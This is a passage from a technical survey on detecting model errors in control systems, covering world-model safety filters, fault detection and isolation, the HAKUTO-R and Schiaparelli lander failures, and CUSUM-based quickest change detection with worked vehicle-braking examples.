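*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses the observed error to change what the robot does, whereas a detector only raises an alarm. The method starts from a safety filter built on a world model, a learned dynamics model that predicts latent states from camera images. The filter has a learned value function V, which estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If V at the predicted next state is too low, a safe policy replaces the task policy.

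Because V comes from practice inside the world model, it inherits the model's errors. Cao and Bansal therefore add a correction at every step:

1. Infer the current latent state from the new camera image, and measure its distance from the state the model predicted.
2. Use adaptive conformal inference to turn the recent distances into a radius.
3. Search for the lowest value of V within that radius of the next predicted state.
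4. Let the safe policy take over if this lowest value is below the threshold.

When predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely intervenes. When errors grow, it assumes a worse outcome and intervenes sooner.

They compared this with three other filters. LatentSafe uses V without correction. UNISafe treats states with high ensemble disagreement as unsafe. ACoFi, by Huriot and colleagues, adjusts its threshold according to how well the safety function's estimates agree with its training targets.

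In one experiment that reproduces the ice problem, a simulated car whose dynamics model was trained on 1,500 runs on a normal surface entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score was no higher inside the zone than outside. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps because the safety function and its targets came from the same wrong model and still matched. The latent prediction error rose sharply on entry. In the run that Cao and Bansal show, the corrected filter steered the car away from the obstacle, while the cars with the other filters hit it.

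In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, the corrected filter had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the others. The researchers then created a mismatch by delaying the images or changing the world model's time step. With the mismatch, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it classified so many states as unfamiliar. The corrected filter completed the most tasks and failed much less often than LatentSafe and ACoFi.

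In the hardware test, an arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin 480 times. The arm replayed recorded movements, half of which had originally failed, and a filter could interrupt them. When the throw was unusually forceful, the corrected filter and UNISafe prevented many failures, while the other two filters prevented few. With delayed images, the corrected filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best filter. Because the movements were replays, the runs did not test whether the robot could finish its task after an interruption.

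Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee, but they do bound the share of steps at which the error exceeds the radius. With the hardware settings, this share is at most 0.45 + 17/T after T steps, with 75 per cent confidence. At 15 steps a second, the bound is above 1 for the first two seconds. It also assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, which a sudden change in the dynamics would violate.

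The radius has a cap, also set from calibration runs, so that the search excludes unrealistic states. A change in the dynamics can cause errors beyond the cap, and the filter then underestimates the danger. The correction also makes the filter slower. One step took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 17 to 18 for the other filters, but this fits within the 67 milliseconds available.

### Scores without error guarantees

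None of the detectors in these benchmarks comes with a bound on its probability of ever raising a false alarm or on its detection delay. Most of the thresholds in the November study raise an alarm on 5 per cent of clean scores, which is about 25 steps in a normal run of 500.

A stricter threshold can make a detector with a good score raise alarms too late to be useful. In the LunarLander benchmark, PEDM raised an alarm only when its score exceeded the highest value in held-out normal data. It ranked first by AUROC, but its average delay was 272 steps out of a possible 334. In the November study, which used a looser threshold, its average delay was 12.5 steps. The faults and environments also differed, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

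Trajectory-level calibration can supply the missing limit on false alarms. If the threshold is set to the highest score from 20 clean runs, the probability that the next clean run raises any alarm is at most 1 in 21, provided that run is exchangeable with the first 20. This holds even if scores rise during every run, because the method compares complete runs. The ranks of successive scores within one run are less suitable for a wealth-based alarm, because a normal rise towards the end of the run would look like a change.

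The threshold then depends on the highest score in a normal run, so a fault in a phase where scores are normally low can go unnoticed for longer. Subtracting each time step's normal score first, as ACTI does, reduces this problem if the engineer estimates the normal scores from separate runs. Clean runs cannot be used to bound the delay because they don't show how large the errors will be after a fault.

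## Telling a wrong model from a failed sensor or actuator

An alarm from any of these monitors could have several causes. The braking vehicle may be on ice, its speedometer may misread, or a brake valve may no longer open fully. The right response depends on the cause, because a vehicle with a broken speedometer can rely on its other sensors, while a vehicle on ice has to drive differently. Engineers have approached this problem since the 1970s with fault detection and isolation, which monitors residuals. Detection establishes that something is wrong, and isolation finds the component responsible. In this field, identification means estimating the size of the fault. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) notes that the size shows whether a failure is partial or total, which affects what the controller should do.

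### Producing a residual

A machine with three copies of a sensor can detect when one fails by comparing it with the other two. *Multimode Diagnosis for Switched Affine Systems with Noisy Measurement* (Dong, Sharifi Kolarijani and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) credits a 1971 thesis by Beard with the idea of replacing such copies with an observer, a model that runs alongside the machine. The model must contain more equations than it needs to calculate the unknown quantities, so that the extra ones can serve as checks. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) calls this analytical redundancy.

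An observer predicts the next state and corrects its prediction by a share L of the latest residual. For the vehicle, with speedometer reading y, speed estimate v̂ and a working value of 7.5 for θ, the update is

v̂ₜ₊₁ = v̂ₜ − 0.75·uₜ + L·(yₜ − v̂ₜ)

The residual is y − v̂. Without faults or disturbances it shrinks to zero, whatever the initial estimate was. With L = 0.5 and full braking on ice, it is 0.55 m/s after one step and 0.83 after two, and it levels off at 1.10. If the speedometer suddenly reads 2 m/s too high on a dry road, the residual jumps to 2 and then halves at every step, because the observer's estimate converges to the wrong reading. A second later the residual is practically zero, although the speedometer still reads 2 m/s too high.

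A parity relation, a method from 1984, eliminates the hidden state instead of estimating it. Suppose the vehicle measures only its distance s from the obstacle, and treat its speed as constant within each step. Then

sₜ₊₂ − 2sₜ₊₁ + sₜ = 0.075·uₜ

The unknown speed cancels out, and the residual is the difference between the two sides. Full braking on ice gives a residual of 5.5 cm. Errors of 1.4 cm in the three distance readings could produce the same value, so this check needs an accurate sensor.

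### Setting the threshold

If all errors have hard limits, designers can add the limits up, which gave the threshold of 0.20 m/s for full braking with exact speed readings. Dong and colleagues derive a threshold for random noise whose large values are at least as rare as those of a Gaussian distribution:

ε = (μ + ζ·√(2 ln(2/β)))·√η

Here ζ describes the spread of the noise, η bounds how strongly the filter that computes the residual passes on noise, and μ is a margin for any remaining start-up error. Once that error has faded, a residual that should be near zero exceeds ε with probability at most β.

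The square root containing β is 2.7 for β = 5 per cent and 3.9 for 0.1 per cent. Earlier thresholds based on Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance of the noise, grow in proportion to √(1/β), which is 4.5 and 31.6 for the same two levels. Lowering the false-alarm rate therefore raises the threshold much less with the new formula. However, β limits the probability of a false alarm only at each time step, whereas an anytime-valid monitor limits it over a whole run.

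### Patterns that name the fault

To isolate faults, designers build several residuals, each insensitive to a different fault. Suppose the vehicle also has an accelerometer. There are now three estimates of the drop in speed over one step: one from the speedometer, one from the accelerometer and one from the brake model, which predicts 0.75·u. Comparing them in pairs gives three residuals, each leaving out one source.

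The thresholds follow from the error limits. Suppose each sensor measures the drop in speed to within 0.02 m/s. Comparing a sensor with the brake model then needs a threshold of 0.22 m/s at full braking. Comparing the two sensors with each other needs a threshold of 0.09 m/s, because their own errors can make them differ by 0.04 m/s and a hill can add another 0.05 m/s, since an accelerometer doesn't register gravity. The table gives the size of each residual in m/s, leaving out noise.

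| Fault during full braking | Speedometer against brake model | Accelerometer against brake model | Speedometer against accelerometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedometer frozen | 0.75 (alarm) | 0 | 0.75 (alarm) |
| Accelerometer stuck at zero | 0 | 0.75 (alarm) | 0.75 (alarm) |
| Braking strength of 2 instead of 7.5 | 0.55 (alarm) | 0.55 (alarm) | 0 |

Each fault sets off a different pair of alarms. *Fault detection and diagnosis* (2019) calls such a pattern a fault signature and describes fault isolation as matching the observed alarms to a signature. Designers can also start from a desired table of signatures and check whether any filters could produce it. The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) adds that the table should make every fault detectable, since a fault that affects no residual has no signature to match.

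The vehicle's table works for one fault at a time. If the braking strength falls to 2 while either sensor is faulty, all three residuals raise an alarm, which shows that at least two sources are wrong but not which ones. This could easily happen on ice if the wheels lock, because a speedometer that counts wheel turns then reads zero while the vehicle slides on, so the speedometer and the brake model fail together. If instead both sensors fail as in the table, both show a drop of zero, and the alarms match the pattern for weak braking. To isolate any number of simultaneous faults, each fault needs a residual that responds to it alone. This is impossible with the vehicle's three sources, because every residual compares two of them.

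*Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) identifies faults by direction instead of by patterns of alarms. Each actuator or sensor fault pushes the outputs and their rates of change in a characteristic direction. To look for one fault, the method first removes the directions of all the others, so it cannot identify a fault whose direction is a combination of theirs.

### Faults that share a pattern

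A brake valve that delivers only 27 per cent of the normal force on a dry road has the same effect as ice, since both reduce the braking strength from 7.5 to 2. All three residuals have the same size and pattern in both cases, so no processing of these data can tell a failed actuator from a wrong assumption about the road. A pressure sensor in the brake line could distinguish them. If the pressure follows the command and the vehicle still brakes too weakly, the valve is not the cause.

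A steep hill is more misleading because it produces the same pattern of residuals as a faulty speedometer. On a 25 per cent downhill gradient, gravity reduces the drop in speed by 0.24 m/s per step, which the speedometer shows and the accelerometer does not. Both residuals that involve the speedometer exceed their thresholds, and the third stays at zero. Yet both sensors and the brakes are working, and only the assumed limit on gradients is wrong. The table has no row for hills, so a program that matches signatures would reject the speedometer, the only sensor that shows the vehicle's true speed.

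Small faults can also produce incomplete patterns. If the speedometer understates the drop by 0.15 m/s, only the comparison between the two sensors raises an alarm, a pattern that matches none of the three signatures. It is safer to ignore tests that raise no alarm and keep every fault that could have caused all the alarms raised. Here, both a speedometer fault and an accelerometer fault remain possible. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) summarises such ambiguities in an isolability matrix, which lists, for each true fault, the faults that remain possible diagnoses.

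Engineers can find many of these limits before they build anything, by counting equations. According to *Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation* (2020), a fault is structurally detectable if its equation belongs to a part of the model with more equations than unknowns. It is isolable from a second fault if this remains true after deleting the second fault's equation. The vehicle with an accelerometer has three equations for one unknown, the true drop in speed. Deleting any one leaves two that can still contradict each other, so each fault is isolable from the others. With only a speedometer and a brake model, there are two equations, so a fault is detectable. But deleting either equation leaves nothing to check the other against, so the two faults are not isolable from each other.

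Recent methods learn from data to tell faults apart, but they face the same limits. *LaplaceDiag* (2026) holds fixed the part of a learned model that predicts from past measurements, and estimates only how the actuators' effects have changed. In the vehicle, ice and a sticking valve would both appear as a weaker brake. *Energy-Based Fault Detection and Isolation Framework for Flat Port-Hamiltonian Mechanical Systems* (2026) trains a neural network on differences in mechanical power to distinguish weakened actuators, abnormal friction and oscillating disturbances. The paper counts faults mistaken for another type separately from missed faults, and maps how both depend on fault severity and excitation. Counting them separately is useful because mistaking one fault for another can trigger the wrong response, while missing a fault leaves the controller unchanged.

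### A fault that an invalidation test missed

Dong and colleagues compared residuals with a test for certain invalidation, using the simulated four-room building from Harirchi and Ozay's work. They designed one filter for normal operation and one for each of two faulty modes. A filter's residual stays near zero in its own mode and moves away from zero in the others. The program detects a fault when the normal filter's residual crosses its threshold, and names the new mode when exactly one residual is within the threshold. Both faults began at step 20, with five minutes between steps:

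| Fault | Residual raises alarm | Residuals name the fault | Invalidation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve of pump 2 stuck halfway, one thermometer reading 10% low | Step 21 | Step 23 | Step 21 |
| Valve of pump 1 stuck halfway | Step 22 | Step 24 | No alarm |

The second fault changed the measured temperatures so little that errors within the bounds could still explain the data. The filters treat the noise as random, so they can react to a small but persistent change. The choice of sensors probably mattered too. Dong and colleagues measured only the four room temperatures, and Harirchi and Ozay had calculated that guaranteeing detection with those sensors could take more than 100 samples.

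The comparison is weak evidence of how often residuals would do better than the invalidation test, because it shows only one run for each fault and the noise variances that Dong and colleagues report are inconsistent with the error bounds they gave the test. Their other simulation is larger, with 1,000 runs for each of six changes between three modes. The filters took five to seven steps on average to identify the new mode, and they chose a wrong one in at most 0.3 per cent of runs. These results depend on having a model of each fault, which the invalidation test does not need to raise an alarm.

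### A correct sensor rejected above the Moon

HAKUTO-R Mission 1, a lander operated by the Japanese company ispace, attempted to land in the Moon's Atlas Crater in April 2023. It kept a running estimate of its altitude using an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation, and measured its distance to the ground with a laser rangefinder. SpaceNews reports that the two altitudes had converged earlier in the descent. When the lander crossed the crater rim, where the ground falls away by about 3 km, the measured altitude rose sharply.

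According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the software classified the discrepancy as a sensor fault and ignored the rangefinder from then on. The rangefinder was right, and the lander was still about 5 km up when its estimated altitude was zero. It had slowed to less than 1 m/s as planned, and it kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell and hit the surface at more than 100 m/s.

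According to SpaceNews, ispace's technology chief, Ryo Ujiie, said at an online briefing that this rule was a deliberate protection against a failure of the sensor hardware. The original landing site was a plain with few craters, where a sudden 3 km change in ground height was hardly conceivable. The company chose the new site after the critical design review of February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. The residual correctly showed a disagreement, but the rule for interpreting it had been designed for the original site.

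Rangefinders can also fail. On ispace's second mission, in June 2025, valid measurements arrived late and the lander could not slow down enough. ispace (2025) attributed the hard landing to the rangefinder and ruled out the guidance software and the propulsion system. The instrument had probably deteriorated in flight or never performed as well as expected. Payload's *ispace Blames Faulty Hardware for Failed Lunar Landing* adds that the rangefinder was a new model, because the supplier of the first mission's rangefinder had stopped making it. Always accepting the rangefinder's measurements would therefore have been a poor replacement for the rule that failed in 2023.

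### A wrong attitude above Mars

Schiaparelli, a test lander of the European Space Agency (ESA), crashed on Mars in October 2016 after a similar disagreement. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, the report of the inquiry he chaired, reconstructs the sequence:

1. When the parachute opened, the lander swung so fast that its rotation exceeded the range of its motion sensor. The sensor raised a saturation flag.
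2. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was rotating steadily at the maximum measurable rate. In reality it was swinging back and forth. The estimated attitude, or orientation, ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, so that the lander appeared to be almost upside down.
3. The radar switched on and returned consistent distances to the ground. To convert these into altitudes, the software multiplied them by the cosine of the estimated tilt, which was negative. The calculated altitude was below ground.
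4. A consistency check between the radar and the motion sensor failed for more than five seconds. The software then used the radar anyway, because the designers had reasoned that landing without it was impossible.
5. At a negative altitude, the conditions for releasing the parachute and stopping the thrusters were satisfied. The thrusters fired for three seconds instead of the planned 30, a figure from ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, and the lander fell from about 3.7 km.

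The designers had considered only one explanation for a failed check, a faulty radar, so the program had no way to treat the failure as evidence of a wrong attitude estimate. The radar was the right sensor to use despite the alarm, but using it could not save the landing because the software kept combining its distances with the wrong attitude estimate.

The motion sensor had not failed either. The inquiry tested it under similar conditions, and it worked normally. Its accelerometers sat away from the lander's centre of gravity, so they also registered rotation, and the rotation reconstructed from their data agreed well with the gyroscope readings. The errors were in how the software interpreted a saturated reading and in how long the saturation flag stayed set. The engineers believed the flag lasted 15 milliseconds but never measured it. Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would probably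 have succeeded if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds.

On both landers, the suspected hardware was sound but an assumption was wrong, about the terrain in one case and a sensor's behaviour in the other. Both programs detected the discrepancy in time, but neither could identify a wrong assumption as the cause.

### What attribution requires

Suppose two sources give values a and b for the same quantity, with residual r = a − b. An error of r in the first source would fully explain the residual, and so would an error of −r in the second. A better filter or threshold can make it more certain that r is not noise, but it cannot help decide between these explanations. Deciding requires a third source, or a prior judgement about which of the two sources is more likely to be wrong.

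Without a third source, engineers have to rely on a prior judgement, which can be a good one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rangefinder produces a false jump of 3 km in one descent out of 1,000, and that a route over a plain has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a real step of that size. A jump on that route is about 1,000 times more likely to be a rangefinder fault than real terrain. If the route instead crosses a 3 km crater rim, a working rangefinder is certain to show the jump, and the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the reading is real. Moving the landing site can therefore reverse the diagnosis without any change to the lander. A rule for rejecting sensors, like a safety proof, depends on assumptions about the operating conditions, and engineers need to check it again when those conditions change.

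A third source helps only if it doesn't share the suspected error. Two altitudes calculated with the same wrong attitude can agree and both be wrong. On Schiaparelli, radar echoes from the ground contradicted the estimate that the lander was upside down, because its radar would then have pointed at the sky. Tolker-Nielsen recommends checks of this kind, such as rejecting a negative altitude or a change from 3.7 km to below ground within one second. He also notes that the radar could have measured the lander's tilt directly. For ispace, an external task force recommended terrain-relative navigation, which determines a lander's position from the ground below it, along with better fault detection and isolation. In *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026), ispace says it will install such a system.

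Changing the input can sometimes take the place of another sensor. A speedometer whose reading drifts upward by 0.55 m/s per step on a dry road produces the same residual in the vehicle's observer as full braking on ice. If the controller releases the brakes, the residual caused by ice halves at every step, because the error in the brake model no longer contributes, while the residual caused by the speedometer stays at 1.10. This test still assumes that the speedometer's error does not depend on braking, so a speedometer that misreads only while the brakes are on would still look like ice.

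## How quickly a change in the dynamics can be detected

A correct diagnosis is of little use if the alarm comes too late. Quickest change detection is the statistical study of when to raise an alarm. In the standard setting, observations follow one distribution until an unknown time, the change point, and a different one afterward. The monitor should raise an alarm soon after the change point but rarely before it.

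### Measuring delay and false alarms

*Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing* (Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides, 2023) uses the two most common measures of detection performance. The mean time to false alarm is the average number of steps until an alarm if nothing ever changes, and designers require it to be at least γ. The worst-case expected delay, which Gary Lorden introduced in 1971, is the average number of steps from the change to the alarm, for the change point and earlier observations that make this average largest.

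The false-alarm requirement has to cover the whole run. Veeravalli and colleagues criticize an earlier formulation that limited only the probability of an alarm before a fixed time m. A monitor could meet that limit by always raising an alarm at step m + 1, which would give zero delay for every later change.

### The CUSUM rule

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, traces the trade-off between delay and false alarms to E. S. Page, who proposed the CUSUM (cumulative sum) rule in 1954. The rule adds up the logs of likelihood ratios, where the likelihood ratio for an observation is its probability density under the new dynamics divided by its density under the old ones.

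Suppose the braking vehicle's disturbance w is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.05 m/s, and the braking strength θ falls from 7.5 to 7.0 as the brakes heat up. Under full braking, the average drop in speed then falls from 0.75 to 0.70 m/s per step. For an observed drop d, the log-likelihood ratio is 20·(0.725 − d), which is positive if d is closer to 0.70. At each step, the monitor does the following:

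1. Calculate the log-likelihood ratio of the new observation.
2. If the running total is negative, reset it to zero.
3. Add the new ratio to the total.
4. Raise an alarm if the total has reached a threshold b.

| Step | Observed drop (m/s) | Log-likelihood ratio | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.74 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
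| 5 | 0.66 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Without the reset, the total would fall by 0.5 per step on average while the brakes were normal, and after a change it would have to recover all of that loss.

A threshold of b = log γ guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least γ. Veeravalli and colleagues' proof can be explained using bettors. At every step, a new bettor joins with a wealth of 1, and all the bettors place fair bets on a change. Before any change, their combined wealth after n steps is n on average. When CUSUM raises an alarm, the most successful bettor alone has at least γ. The average number of steps until the alarm is therefore at least γ.

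### The information rate sets the delay

After the change, the total rises on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and the old distribution:

I = average of log(new density / old density) under the new dynamics

This is the information rate, the average evidence per step. Since the total has to reach log γ, the delay is about log γ / I. Lorden proved that, for independent observations, no rule can do better as false alarms become rare:

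worst-case expected delay ≥ (log γ / I)·(1 + o(1))

The term o(1) vanishes as γ grows. Tze Leung Lai extended the bound in 1998 to observations that depend on earlier ones, as in a dynamical system. The main condition, according to *Minimizing Information Leakage of Abrupt Changes in Stochastic Systems* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021), is that the average log-likelihood ratio after the change converges to a constant I. CUSUM attains the bound. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2026) reports that CUSUM has also been proved exactly optimal for independent observations at any false-alarm rate.

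For Gaussian noise, I is half the square of the shift in the mean, measured in standard deviations. The fall from 7.5 to 7.0 shifts the mean by one standard deviation, so I is 0.5. If the designers accept one false alarm per 864,000 steps of full braking, or about 32,000 stops from 20 m/s, then log γ is 13.7 and the delay is about 27 steps, or one entire stop. If θ falls only to 7.25, the shift is half as large, I is a quarter as large, and the delay is about 109 steps, or four stops. Making false alarms ten times rarer has a much smaller effect, adding about 5 steps to the first delay and 18 to the second.

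### Rare false alarms or probably none

A detector with a mean time of γ steps between false alarms will still raise one eventually. If false alarms arrive at a constant average rate, the probability of at least one is 63 per cent within the first γ steps and 99 per cent within 5γ steps. The anytime-valid monitors described earlier satisfy a stricter requirement, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

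Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon*, show what this requirement costs. They let the CUSUM threshold rise with the number n of steps taken so far:

b(n) = log(ζ(r)·nʳ/δ)

Here δ is the permitted probability of ever raising a false alarm, r is any number above 1, and ζ(r) is the sum of 1/iʳ over all positive integers i. With δ at 5 per cent and r = 2, the threshold is 10.1 at the end of the vehicle's first stop and 30.8 after 32,000 stops. The delay for the fall to 7.0 therefore grows from about 20 steps to about 62, compared with a constant 27 under the ordinary rule. Huang and Veeravalli prove that the delay of any rule with such a guarantee must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the length of the run.

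Other rules with the same guarantee can be much slower. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) analyses a rule that computes a confidence set for the unknown parameter after every step and raises an alarm when no value lies in all the sets so far. This is similar to an exact membership set becoming empty. For a change of fixed size at a late time T, the rule's detection delay grows like √T, because the old data dominate each new estimate.

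### How the delay depends on the input

Now suppose the disturbance is uniform between −0.05 and 0.05 m/s, and the vehicle rolls onto ice while braking very lightly, at u = 0.05. The assumed range of θ, from 6 to 9, allows speed drops between −0.02 and 0.095 m/s. Ice, with θ = 2, produces drops between −0.04 and 0.06 m/s. A drop below −0.02 m/s contradicts the model. On ice this has probability 0.2 per step, so the first contradiction takes five steps on average, but none can occur if the vehicle coasts.

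The table compares this with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05. The Gaussian column gives log γ / I for a change from the weakest allowed brakes, θ = 6, to ice, with γ = 864,000 as before.

| Brake command u | Uniform noise: average steps to a contradiction | Gaussian noise: approximate delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | Never |
| 0.025 | 10 | 683 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 171 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 43 |
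| 0.25 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Halving a light brake command doubles the delay under uniform noise and quadruples it under Gaussian noise. At u = 0.05, Gaussian noise with the same variance as the uniform noise would give a delay of 57 steps. Under uniform noise, some drops on ice are impossible in the old model, so the information rate is infinite and the Lorden and Lai bounds give no useful limit. The delay then depends on how often an impossible drop occurs. The results in the uniform column also depend on the disturbances being random rather than steady.

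In a system with several states, the information rate is an average over the states and inputs that occur after the change. It therefore depends on the controller as well as the change, and the same fault can be detected quickly under one controller and slowly under another.

### How feedback masks a change

Good feedback corrects the effects of a change, which can remove the evidence for it. Suppose a controller slows the vehicle by a steady 0.15 m/s per step, which requires u = 0.2 when θ is 7.5. If θ falls to 5, the vehicle slows by only 0.10 m/s per step until the controller raises u to 0.3, which restores the original 0.15. A monitor that records only the speed then has an information rate of zero, although the brakes have lost a third of their strength.

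A monitor that records the commands can still detect the change. At u = 0.3 the old model predicts a drop of 0.225 m/s, so the residual is −0.075, compared with −0.05 if the controller had left u at 0.2. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05, feedback therefore raises this monitor's information rate from 0.5 to 1.1 and cuts its detection delay from 27 steps to 12.

Recording the commands helps less if the vehicle rarely brakes hard, because under Gaussian noise the information rate is proportional to the square of the command, u². Masking also affects residuals in practice. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes that faults are harder to detect under feedback. In one of its experiments, two residuals reacted to a fault, but one returned to normal once the system had settled. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) finds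 a similar difficulty with gradual changes. A system close to instability recovers more slowly from small disturbances, but if a controller is constantly correcting it, slow recovery alone makes it hard to tell when stability has been lost.

### Probing inputs

A probing input is one that the controller applies to learn about the dynamics, even though the task doesn't require it. For the vehicle under uniform noise, one step of braking just above u = 0.25 always exposes ice. If the vehicle taps its brakes this way every ten seconds, the average detection delay is five seconds, and each tap slows the vehicle by about 0.19 m/s on a dry road. Tapping every second cuts the average delay to half a second, but the vehicle loses ten times as much speed over the same period.

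Short, strong probes are more efficient than long, weak ones. One step at u = 0.25 removes as much speed as ten steps at u = 0.025, but supplies ten times as much information under Gaussian noise.

A larger input can also hide a fault, because the uncertainty in the model may grow with the input. *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014) compares how fast the fault's effect and the alarm threshold grow with the input. A larger input makes the fault easier to detect if the fault's effect grows faster than the threshold, and harder to detect otherwise. With θ = 7.5 as the working value, the vehicle's threshold is 0.05 + 0.15·u. A tailwind that adds 0.10 m/s per step exceeds the threshold of 0.05 while the vehicle coasts, but not the threshold of 0.20 under full braking. A monitor that has to detect ice as well as wind therefore needs data from both braking and coasting.

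Veeravalli and colleagues study controlled sensing, the choice of actions for detection, with a finite set of actions and a finite list of possible new dynamics. Their monitor estimates the most likely of these dynamics from a window of recent observations and chooses the action with the highest information rate for that estimate. At a few scheduled times it chooses an action at random, because two kinds of new dynamics may look the same under the currently preferred action. Exploring in a fixed share ε of all steps would lengthen the delay by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − ε), so they reduce this share as γ grows. They prove that the delay then approaches log γ / I, where I is the highest information rate of any action. The guarantee on false alarms holds for any way of choosing actions.

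*Learning Where to Look* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) considers reinforcement learning in environments that change abruptly. A policy that has learned to maximize reward may avoid the actions that would expose a change, so the learner must explore deliberately. Cycling through all the exploratory actions wastes time if only a few of them reveal the change. The method instead treats the log-likelihood ratio as a reward and applies a standard rule for balancing well-tried actions against uncertain ones. It restarts this rule at regular intervals because the rule would otherwise settle on whichever action looked best before the change and rarely try the others.

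Lubenia and Banerjee add a limit on the share of time that each test may run before a change. Their algorithm uses the most informative test while the CUSUM total is at or above zero. When the total falls below zero, the algorithm switches to a test that uses fewer resources, or pauses, for a time that depends on how far the total fell. After a change, the total mostly rises, so the most informative test runs nearly all the time. Their earlier version, which assumes the new dynamics are known, meets the limits exactly and has, to a first approximation, the same detection delay as running the most informative test constantly.

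### Weighing detection against reward

*Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (Banerjee, Liu and How, 2016) studies this trade-off in Markov decision processes, models in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. These probabilities change once, at an unknown time. The obvious approach is to follow the best policy for the old model until a detector raises an alarm, then switch to the best policy for the new one. This performs badly if the old policy has a low information rate.

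Their alternative uses two thresholds, B and a higher one, A. While the evidence for a change is below B, the controller follows the old policy. Between B and A, when it has some reason to suspect a change, it gives up some reward to gain information by choosing the action with the highest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. Above A, it switches to the new policy.

They tested this on a simulated warehouse that orders stock to meet random demand. At the change point, demand switches from a Poisson distribution with mean 2 to a uniform distribution with a higher mean. The old policy keeps little stock, which hides the change, because stock falls to zero whether demand exceeds it by one unit or by ten. The table shows average discounted costs over 1,000 runs, so lower is better:

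| Largest stock and penalty per lost sale | Change point known | One threshold | Two thresholds | Information rate: old policy / maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units, 100 | 4,057 | 4,980 | 4,579 | 2.56 / 8.45 |
| 20 units, 200 | 4,229 | 5,678 | 5,051 | 2.56 / 8.45 |
| 10 units, 100 | 2,336 | 2,619 | 2,515 | 1.17 / 1.72 |
| 10 units, 300 | 2,550 | 2,920 | 2,813 | 1.61 / 1.72 |

A controller that does not know the change point always incurs some extra cost. In the six settings tested, the second threshold removed 29 to 43 per cent of that extra cost, and it helped least where the old policy was already almost as informative as possible. The method also had slightly lower costs than an approximate planner that treats the change as a hidden state and needs much more computation. Banerjee and colleagues tuned the thresholds for the lowest cost in each setting and gave the controller both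 models, so the savings would probably be smaller in a real warehouse. The method also lacks a safety constraint.

In *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change*, Dahlin, Bose and Veeravalli (2022) study when to switch controllers if the old policy stays fixed until the switch. Switching too early runs the new controller on the old system, and switching too late leaves the old controller running on the new system. They weigh the expected loss from each error and prove that the best alarm threshold depends on the current state. Their analysis assumes that both models are known and that the effect of the starting state fades quickly.

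### Changes designed to leak little information

Russo and Proutiere look for controllers that make a change as hard to detect as possible. They do this to protect privacy, since sensor data from a building can reveal when someone enters or leaves. They measure privacy as 1/I, so doubling the privacy doubles the shortest achievable detection delay.

If the observer records both states and inputs, the information rate has two parts, one from the difference between the old and new dynamics and one from any difference between the controller's behaviour before and after the change. The controller can remove the second part by not reacting to the change. For a constant push on a linear system with Gaussian noise, the first part doesn't depend on the controller.

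If the observer records only the states, the controller can counteract the push and hide part of it. In one example with two states and one input, the calculated information rate is 0.37 for an observer who also records the inputs. For one who records only the states, the controller can reduce the rate to 0.12, which makes the shortest detection delay three times as long. The controller cannot hide the rest of the push because a single input can cancel it in only one direction. For an engineer who wants to detect changes, this result is a reason to give the monitor the commands as well as the sensor readings.

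### When the new dynamics are unknown

The lower bound on the delay holds for any monitor, whether or not its designers know the new dynamics. CUSUM can't calculate its log-likelihood ratios without the new dynamics. If these are on a finite list, Veeravalli and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, not knowing which entry is correct adds no delay. For a continuous range of parameter values, Lubenia and Banerjee list three approaches. A generalized likelihood ratio test uses the new value that best fits the recent data. A mixture test averages the likelihood over many values. A robust test uses the least favourable value, which is the hardest to detect.

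The robust test is the easiest to compute. Suppose designers want to detect a fall from θ = 6 to 5 or lower, and design CUSUM for θ = 5. On ice, where θ is 2, with u = 0.05 and Gaussian noise, the total rises by an average of 0.035 per step, so detection takes 391 steps. If the designers had known that θ would be 2, the total would rise by 0.08 per step and detection would take 171. Changes smaller than the designers planned for are a greater problem. If θ falls only to 5.7, the observations still fit 6 better than 5, so the total tends to fall and an alarm may take an extremely long time. The same happens if θ rises to 10.

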